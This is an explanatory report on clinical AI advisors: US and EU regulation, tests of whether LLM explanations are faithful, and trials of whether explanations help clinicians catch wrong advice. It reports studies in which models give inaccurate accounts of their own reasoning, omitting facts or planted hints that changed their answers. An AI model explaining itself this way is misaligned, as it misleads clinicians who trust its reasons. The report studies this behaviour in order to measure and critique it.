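A clinician who checks only some recommendations will sometimes follow wrong advice that a check would have caught. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, this is over-reliance. Fok and Weld object that this definition depends on something she could not have known. They would call her reliance appropriate if she had good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. That expectation might come from the AI's past accuracy overall, on similar cases, or when it gives a particular answer. For example, a doctor who knows that an advisor rarely raises false alarms can accept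 its positive answers and look harder at its negative ones.

### When US law treats an advisor as a medical device

In the United States, whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software that made it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it interprets the law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 29 to replace a version from three weeks earlier. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

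1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them when deciding about a patient.

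The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options, such as a ranked list of treatments. Software that gives a single specific diagnosis or directive normally fails it. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that names a single diagnosis because all the alternatives are highly improbable.

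The advisor that answers "heart disease" or "no heart disease" would probably have trouble meeting these criteria. It could meet the first, because it works from written findings rather than the ECG trace. But a yes-or-no diagnosis is a specific output, and for a man in his sixties with chest pain, the alternatives are not highly improbable. If the advisor listed the possible causes of his pain in order of likelihood, it might avoid regulation. A list also gives the doctor alternatives to compare, like the paths to all three exits of the maze.

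Software that supports urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that time pressure increases automation bias. Its guidance therefore distinguishes software that predicts a patient's general risk of heart trouble from software that predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a March 2026 presentation by Faruq and Deoras, lists an alarm for sepsis or stroke among the functions that remain devices. The trauma experiment gives the FDA's reasoning some support, since participants often chose an answer before they had heard all the findings.

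### What the FDA recommends telling clinicians

The guidance recommends several kinds of information for meeting the fourth criterion. The table sorts them by whether they supply reasons, a record or a means of checking.

| Item | Information in the software or its labelling | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Intended use, users and patients | Record: where it should apply |
| (b) | Required patient information, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be | Means of checking |
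| (c)(i) | Summary of the method, such as expert opinion, statistics or machine learning | Reasons, in general terms |
| (c)(ii) | Data behind the software, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their patients | Record |
| (c)(iii) | Results of validation studies, including groups with untested or highly variable performance | Record |
| (d) | Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | Means of checking |

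Half of these items concern the track record, although the criterion is about reviewing recommendations. The FDA also says it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the particular patient, which amounts to asking for the software's reasons.

One of the guidance's examples, software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease according to practice guidelines, combines all three. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient's data match the criteria for each treatment and reports whether any expected information was missing. A doctor could check this fairly easily. It would be harder to get a comparable explanation from a language model that writes advice without applying explicit criteria.

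None of the items calls for evidence that clinicians catch more errors with this information, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability.

The FDA's guidance is not binding. It sets out the agency's current interpretation of the law, and developers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The four criteria determine only whether software counts as a device. If it doesn't, the FDA does not review its test results before clinicians start using it, so clinicians have to rely on their own checks and on what the developer tells them.

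A doctor may also be using software for a purpose its developer didn't intend. Whether the device rules apply depends on the developer's intent, so a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside them even when a doctor asks it for a diagnosis.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union asks for similar information, but for software that it regulates. Its AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

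Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could make it unsafe. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. The article requires information that helps explain the output only where applicable, so it puts more weight on the system's documented performance than on the reasons for its output.

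Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and override it. This comes closer to the checking view, but a doctor who can override an advisor may still not know when she should.

Neither article applies to AI advisors yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage of patients. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of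 the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

Many advisors could remain exempt for some time after these dates, because the requirements will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal that would exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements but allow the Commission to add specific rules later. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that, in the negotiations over the 2026 amendments, the Council, which represents the member states, kept devices under both the AI Act and medical device law. The exemption is still under discussion as part of a wider revision of device law, and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position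 in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU (2026).

### A US disclosure rule that is about to end

Another US agency requires something close to a track record for prediction tools in hospital record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals rely on the certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software that offers a tool such as a sepsis alert has had to give users 31 "source attributes". They cover who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it.

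HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the information must cover uses for which the tool is not suitable. Developers must provide it in plain language but may put it behind a link, so a doctor looking at an alert might never see it.

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement began, ONC proposed removing it. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would have dropped 34 of the 60 certification criteria, and it singled out these "model card" requirements for complete removal. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a February 2026 letter, the California Attorney General compared the model cards to nutrition labels.

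The final rule, which ONC announced on October 26, 2026, drops only 14 criteria. But it eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Under ONC's final *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* rule (2026), most changes take effect on December 27, 2026 and the rest on January 1, 2027. The model card requirement is therefore still in force in early December, but only for a few more weeks.

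ONC's complaint about usefulness has some basis, since the pathologists testing the prostate cancer tool got little help from standard performance figures until its developers turned them into a practical rule. But the lack of evidence that the attributes help doesn't show that they are useless, and clinicians had little time to learn to use them. Developers can still publish the information, and hospitals can demand it before buying a tool.

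### Changes agreed in advance

An advisor's record can go out of date when its developer changes the software. For medical devices, US law lets a developer agree on some changes with the FDA beforehand, in a "predetermined change control plan". FDA guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again each time.

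Article 13 of the EU's AI Act likewise requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe changes the developer planned at the time of the original assessment. A doctor who knows an update is coming can tell when to be cautious, but to decide which of the new version's recommendations to check, she also needs to know how it performs on patients like hers. Neither arrangement helps her with a chatbot that falls outside device regulation, because its developer can replace the model without agreeing on anything in advance.

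## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that change the answer

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be wrong. It is incomplete if it leaves out a fact that affected the answer, and unsound if it cites a fact that made no difference. If the advisor clears the man in his forties without mentioning his age, the doctor won't expect a different answer for the man in his sixties. If it cites his normal cholesterol, which made no difference, she will expect a different answer for a man with high cholesterol and won't get one.

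Researchers mostly look for these faults with two tests. In one, they ask the model what change to the patient's details would alter its answer, then make that change and ask again. In the other, they delete a finding the model cited and ask again. Anyone can run either test on a chatbot, but the results of a deletion are much harder to interpret than they seem.

### Asking what would change the answer

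Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks the model what would have to be different for him to be rated low risk, and gets the answer that a systolic pressure of 110 would be enough. Researchers call this answer a self-generated counterfactual. It is valid if the model does rate the man as low risk when his pressure is changed to 110, and minimal if no smaller change would have produced that rating.

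A useful reply has to be both valid and close to the original patient. If the model's answer switches at 128, a reply of "110" is valid but doesn't tell the doctor how the model would rate patients between 110 and 135. A reply of "133" is close but invalid, and would lead her to expect a low-risk rating that the model won't give.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model assessed every possible case in three simplified datasets, on heart disease, income and house prices, to show where its answers actually switched. The heart disease data contained 1,936 patients, covering every combination of the chosen values for age, sex, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol.

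When the researchers simply asked for a change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave a working change, but on the heart disease data its changes overshot the smallest one that would have worked by an average of half the full range of the data. In 34 percent of cases, it chose the most extreme patient available. A doctor learns little from hearing that a very old man with very high blood pressure would get a different answer.

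When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually made one that was too small. On the income data, the share of valid changes fell from an average of 97 percent to 36 percent. On the heart disease data, the models found the smallest working change for only 10 to 19 percent of patients. Random variation in the answers doesn't explain this, because when the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91 percent of its failed changes failed under every wording.

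Larger models may be better at this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models would reverse their own verdicts. The share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The 2025 experiment found no clear link between performance and a model's general ability, but its smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues tested models as small as one billion. They also couldn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked, because nobody can list every possible film review.

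One of their results should worry anyone who judges explanations by how sensible they sound. In one version of the experiment, the models first named the reasons for their verdict and then edited those parts of the text. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words people had marked as important, but they reversed the verdict less often.

The medical evidence is weaker. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After a model answered, the researchers picked another of the listed options, and the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the patient's details that would make that option correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3 percent) succeeded.

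In one success, MedGemma, Google's medical model, answered a question about the starting dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man weighing 50 kilograms. It then doubled his weight in the question, and its answer rose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o mini was supposed to edit a question about which biopsy finding was most specific to a young man's bowel disease so that the answer would change. It changed the patient's sex to female but gave the same answer as before.

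The heparin success shows that the model knows the dose depends on weight, but doctors know that too, so the result reveals nothing specific to the model. The failures are also hard to interpret, because sometimes no small change to a patient will make an arbitrary option correct. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged the realism of most of the changes, including some of its own, and no clinician checked them. The 2025 experiment is therefore better evidence about whether models know what would change their answers, even though its patients were much simpler.

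### Deleting a finding the model cited

The same three researchers ran a deletion test on the same six models and apparently the same 150 questions. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had each model answer a question and name the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. A model's score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed its answer:

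score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts

Only 23.3 percent of the concepts the models cited changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2 percent) than for incorrect ones (39.8 percent). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

The main example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. When asked what further tests would most likely show, GPT-4o mini chose low parathyroid hormone. Its stated reason was that the girl had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause all of these problems.

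| Concept the model cited | Answer after its removal | How the researchers counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual facial features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Heart defect | Changed to "double bubble sign", a sign of a blocked bowel | Used |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Used |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Used |

This gives a score of 3 out of 5, but hardly any of the results are easy to interpret. The girl's facial features and heart defect both point to DiGeorge syndrome, so a good paediatrician might well keep the diagnosis without the facial features. The mother's history points towards other diagnoses, so the model may have taken it into account and correctly given it less weight than the rest.

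The last two concepts don't appear in the description of the girl, at least as the researchers print it. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own conclusion, and low parathyroid function is practically the answer it chose. It isn't clear what the researchers could have removed. If they left the question as it was, the answer changed by chance, and if they removed the answer option, the model had to choose something else. Without these two concepts, the score would be 1 out of 3.

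### Why an unchanged answer proves little

A diagnosis supported by several findings can stay the same when one is removed, even if the model used them all. Suppose an advisor adds up points and answers "heart disease" at 3 or more. It gives 2 points for being over sixty, 1 for being male, 1 for a flat ST segment and 2 for angina during exercise. The man in his sixties has a flat ST segment but no angina during exercise, so he has 4 points. Deleting his age leaves 2 points and changes the answer, but deleting his sex or his ST segment leaves 3 and does not. The advisor therefore scores 1 out of 3 on the deletion test, although it used all three findings.

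Now suppose that he also has angina during exercise. He scores 6, and no single deletion brings him below 4. The advisor's score falls to 0 out of 4, although an explanation that cited all four findings would be perfectly true. If a patient's total is *S* and the threshold is *t*, deleting a finding worth *w* points changes the answer only if

*S* − *w* < *t*, or equivalently *w* > *S* − *t*

The test therefore depends heavily on how far the patient is from the threshold. Patients far above it are the clear cases, which models more often get right. This could explain why correct answers scored lower, even if the models used no shortcuts and invented no reasons. In Bolla and colleagues' data, deletions changed answers more often on harder questions, which fits this explanation. The researchers didn't test it by removing several findings together, though they acknowledge that a deletion can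 leave overlapping clues in place.

An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the deleted finding. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, the models gave the same answer in 73 to 96 percent of the repeats, depending on the model. Harmless rewording also changed many answers.

| Model | Exam questions answered correctly | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
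|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma 27B | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, removing a concept they had labeled important changed the answer no more often than rephrasing the question did. The comparison is rough because a paraphrase alters the whole question, and removing findings the model had not cited would have been a better control. Still, a model whose answer to a question is unstable will often change it no matter what is deleted, and that answer is also more likely to be wrong. This would raise the scores of incorrect answers even if their explanations were no more faithful.

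So 23.3 percent could underestimate or overestimate the share of cited reasons that were real reasons for the answer. It also comes from exam questions and six fairly modest models, none among the strongest of 2026.

Stronger models give similar results on a similar test, which has the same problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. Blanking out one reasoning step at a time changed the answer for only about 10 percent of the steps. But these models answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly, so most of their answers were probably well supported. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, removing single steps can't show whether a step was unnecessary or merely overlapped with the rest.

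How strongly a model favours each diagnosis is a finer measure than whether its answer changes. In one case in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), removing a mention of myasthenia gravis from the patient's history cut the model's margin in favour of that diagnosis by 6.13 points. The diagnosis still ranked first, so a deletion test that checked only for a changed answer would have recorded no effect. In another case, the margin fell by 9.50 points and the diagnosis dropped to second place.

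Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that deletion tests are unreliable for language models altogether. Besides overlapping evidence and random variation, they point out that a model may use its general knowledge to fill the gap. Deleting a finding therefore isn't the same as reversing it. If a doctor deletes "flat ST segment" from the older man's description, the advisor may assume something typical for a man of his age. To learn how it would answer for her next patient, whose ST segment is normal, she has to enter "normal".

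### Facts the explanation leaves out

Testing only the findings a model cites can't reveal whether it left out others that affected its answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore removed each fact in a question in turn, whether or not the model had cited it. They used 30 exam questions about individual patients and three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They collected 50 answers to each version of a question to measure changes in how often the model chose each option.

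Let *p*(*y*) be the share of answers that choose option *y* for the original question, and *q*(*y*) the share after removing a fact. The effect of that fact is

effect = Σ *q*(*y*) ln( *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) )

summed over all the options. Suppose an advisor answers "heart disease" 90 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time once the ST segment is gone. The effect is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. The most common answer hasn't changed, but the fact clearly mattered.

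The researchers then calculated the correlation between each fact's effect and the share of explanations that cited it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations cited facts in proportion to their effects, and 0 that citations and effects were unrelated. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. With only 30 questions, the uncertainty is large (for Claude, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59), so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The scores suggest that the explanations were only slightly accurate about which facts affected the answers.

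One question concerned a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. She was alert when she reached the hospital, but refused fluids and meals. The model had to choose her long-term treatment from options that included talking therapy and inpatient psychiatric care.

| Fact about the patient | Effect on Claude's answers | Share of Claude's explanations that cited it |
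|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refuses further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Low blood pressure and slow pulse | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's alertness affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, but Claude never mentioned it. A doctor who read the explanation would have no reason to expect different advice for a similar patient who arrived confused.

This method also has trouble with overlapping evidence, as Matton and colleagues acknowledge. If either of two findings is enough for a diagnosis, removing one of them has almost no effect, and an explanation that cites both will look unsound. But overlap can't explain the cheerleader's case, where removing an uncited fact had a large effect.

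Adding a fact gives even clearer evidence of omission, because the researchers know exactly what changed. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each exam question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85 percent of cases. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. The researchers used an automated search for these mentions, which may have missed subtle ones. A doctor could easily give a similar hint by accident. If she writes that she suspects a pulmonary embolism and the advisor agrees, its explanation may cite only the patient's symptoms, even if her suspicion changed the answer.

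Luo and colleagues propose changing the answer to fit the explanation. Their method removes every fact the model didn't cite, asks the model again and shows the user only the new answer. They tried it on general-knowledge questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. The correlation between what the explanations cited and what affected the answers rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one small model, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another.

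In medicine, deleting the facts an advisor didn't cite could be dangerous, because one of them might be a fact that should affect the answer, such as failing kidneys. But a doctor could use the deletion as a check. If the advisor's answer repeatedly changes without those facts, its explanation left out something important.

### Removing all the stated reasons at once

Changing all the stated reasons together avoids much of the problem of overlapping evidence. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes such a test for software that matches patients to clinical trials. The software reads a patient's record and a trial's entry criteria, decides whether the patient is eligible and gives its reasons. When it rejected a patient, the researchers had a language model edit the record so that none of the stated reasons applied. Another language model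 checked the edit, and the software then decided again. If the stated reasons were the only obstacles, it should have accepted the patient this time.

One clinician reviewed 15 to 18 of the edited records for each system and judged about 80 percent of them valid. The researchers used these judgements to correct the results.

| System | Rejections reversed | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% |
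| TrialGPT, GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% |
| Matcher asked what would have to change, GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| The same matcher without that request | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| ZSPM, GPT-4.1 | 26.6% | 24.1% |
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% |

Reasons can still overlap, since a patient may fail two criteria. Software that cites only one has given a true reason, even though removing it won't make the patient eligible. But one of the matchers had to list the changes that would make the patient eligible, so an incomplete list from that matcher is a mistake. It still reversed only about 56 percent of its rejections after correction. The criteria in trial matching are also written down in advance, which should make it easier to explain why a patient fails than why a diagnosis seems likely.

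In VERDICT, the researchers' own system, a language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical statements. A separate program then works out the decision and the smallest set of changes that would reverse it. Making those changes to the logical statements always reverses the decision, because the program calculates both from the same rules. The language model can still misread the record, which helps explain why the figure in the table is below 100 percent.

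VERDICT's lead over the other systems is less certain than it looks. The clinician found only 7 of its 15 edited records valid, and its corrected figure could plausibly be from 56 to 95 percent, which overlaps the range of 65 to 82 percent for the best of the other systems. The design also needs explicit criteria. A hospital could apply it to a treatment guideline, but no written rules settle every diagnosis of chest pain.

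### How a partly false explanation can still help

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some of the reasons in them are false. These results therefore need not conflict with the simulation tests, in which Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved predictions for all 18 models.

Suppose the advisor explains its answer by the patient's age and resting ECG, but only age changes the answer. The doctor then has to predict its answers for 100 variants of the patient. Twenty have a different age and get a different answer. Five have a different ECG and seventy differ in something else, and all of these get the original answer.

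| Variants | Correct predictions if she always expects the same answer | Correct predictions if she follows the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that differ in age | 0 | 20 |
| 5 that differ in ECG | 5 | 0 |
| 70 that differ in something else | 70 | 70 |
| 5 identical repeats | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 95 |

The explanation removes three quarters of her mistakes, although one of the two reasons it cites is false. It helps because the true reason applies to more variants than the false one. But every prediction she makes about a patient with a different ECG is now wrong, and she can't tell this from her good results with the other patients.

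For the man in his forties, the doctor can treat the advisor's explanation as a list of things to test. If it cites his age, she can ask again with a higher age, in a new conversation so that the earlier answer doesn't influence the next one. If the advisor answers "no heart disease" at 45 and "heart disease" at 75, she can try 60, then the middle of whichever half contains the switch, and so on. Five trials locate the switch to within about a year, provided the answer switches only once and doesn't vary between repeats.

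She then knows from the advisor's behaviour, rather than its stated reasons, roughly what it will say about older men with the same findings, but not whether it will be right. The age she found may also not apply to a man with one more abnormal finding. For example, an advisor that used the points described earlier would answer "heart disease" at any age for a man with a flat ST segment and angina during exercise.

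## Whether explanations or records help clinicians reject wrong advice

A doctor who knows the patient age at which an AI advisor's answer changes must still decide whether to believe the answer. Researchers can study that decision by selecting patients with known diagnoses, making some of the advice wrong, and counting how often clinicians follow the wrong advice.

Many trials report only how often clinicians were right overall, which can hide what happened when the advice was wrong. If *q* is the share of cases in which the advisor is right, *a* the clinicians' accuracy in those cases and *b* their accuracy in the rest, then

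overall accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose an AI advisor is right 80 percent of the time. Doctors who use it make the right diagnosis in 85 percent of the cases where it is right and 40 percent of the cases where it is wrong, or 76 percent overall. The developer then adds explanations that make both right and wrong answers more convincing. Now the doctors are right in 95 percent of the cases where the advisor is right and 20 percent of the cases where it is wrong, or 80 percent overall. A trial would show an improvement of 4 percentage points, although the doctors now correct only half as many of the advisor's mistakes.

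So a useful trial reports *b* separately and compares clinicians who had an explanation or a record with clinicians who saw the same advice without it, but few trials do both.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heatmap explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals across 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions (Axios, *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). Three of the six predictions came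 from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to ignore the prediction.

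| What clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, predictions only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' performance fell about 2 points less when the biased model came with heatmaps, but this difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Heatmaps might have prevented more than half of the drop or none of it. Even at the favourable end of that interval, clinicians did worse with the biased model and its heatmaps than they had done alone.

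The result applies to heatmaps, not to reasons given in words. A clinician who sees a heatmap highlighting the collarbone has to work out that the model is reacting to the patient's age, whereas the sentence "the patient is over 80" would make this obvious. But a language model might leave age out of its explanation, just as Claude never mentioned that the cheerleader was alert. Clinicians would also have learned what was wrong from a behaviour description such as "overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80", but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

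Other studies have found little benefit from heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's predictions and 88.5 percent with predictions and heatmaps, so adding heatmaps raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. When an emergency department tried an accurate model with heatmaps on real patients, none of the 45 participating physicians changed their diagnoses. Heatmaps may therefore fail to help doctors accept correct advice, as well as failing to help them spot wrong advice.

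Of the 51 imaging studies in the review, only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the unfavourable studies, clinicians accepted the wrong answer in 86 percent of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. In the other, more detailed explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer. Both favourable studies used methods designed to prevent over-reliance. One deliberately made the AI harder to use, and the other showed contrasting explanations.

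In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 40 radiographers and 54 students each assessed three sets of arm and hand X-rays with feedback from an AI model. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 sets, which came from a hospital. Participants gave their own opinion of each image, then saw a heatmap, and later saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. Their trust in the AI fell during the study, which was reasonable given how often it was wrong. Everyone saw the heatmaps before the diagnosis, so the study can't show whether heatmaps helped or hindered people in rejecting wrong diagnoses.

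### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). They asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The cases came from published image quizzes, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

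The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The short answers averaged about 63 words, but they mostly repeated the description of the patient or gave very brief reasons.

| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
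|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0 to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3 to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The last column has ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one. The lower figure in each range is for correct explanations. With step-by-step reasoning, every wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation.

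Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw short answers, but they also received better advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. If, for illustration, radiologists were right 90 percent of the time with correct advice and 30 percent with wrong advice, one more correct answer in 20 would raise their accuracy by 0.05 × 60 = 3 points. This suggests that better advice could account for a good part of the difference.

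Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. First, they ran a regression that adjusted for whether each AI diagnosis and explanation was correct. Radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with short answers (coefficient 0.504). Second, they looked only at the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Reasoning had no significant benefit in this group. Radiologists were right 94.0 percent of the time with reasoning, 95.8 percent with the list, 89.6 percent with short answers and 77.6 percent without AI.

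The two analyses don't necessarily conflict. Radiologists with any form of AI did so well on the restricted set of patients that a better explanation could add little, and Spitzer and colleagues note that the restriction removed patients for whom AI support made the most difference. The regression kept all the patients but assumed that wrong diagnoses are all about equally easy to reject. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, reasoning led short answers by 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9. The advantage of reasoning is therefore plausible but uncertain.

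Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with short answers, so there is no sign that the reasoning helped them reject bad advice. The figure for reasoning comes from only four patients, whom 23 radiologists assessed. Spitzer and colleagues also counted every diagnosis that matched GPT-4's as following it, so some of these radiologists may have made the same mistake without help. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors, which may be true compared with the list.

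The reasoning may instead have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation, radiologists followed it 94.0 percent of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 81.2 percent if they saw a short answer. When the explanation was correct, the two rates were nearly equal, at 90.8 and 90.1 percent. If radiologists had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, faulty reasoning should have led some of them to reject it. The comparisons did not all involve the same patients, so they are only weak evidence that the reasoning persuaded radiologists more than it informed them.

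When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, although it gave them the most alternatives. In three of the seven cases with a wrong first choice, the correct diagnosis was lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. This is a problem for the FDA's guidance, which relies on clinicians to review advice independently and is generally more lenient towards software that offers several options. However, GPT-4 was wrong about partly different patients in each format, and some of its errors may have been more tempting than others.

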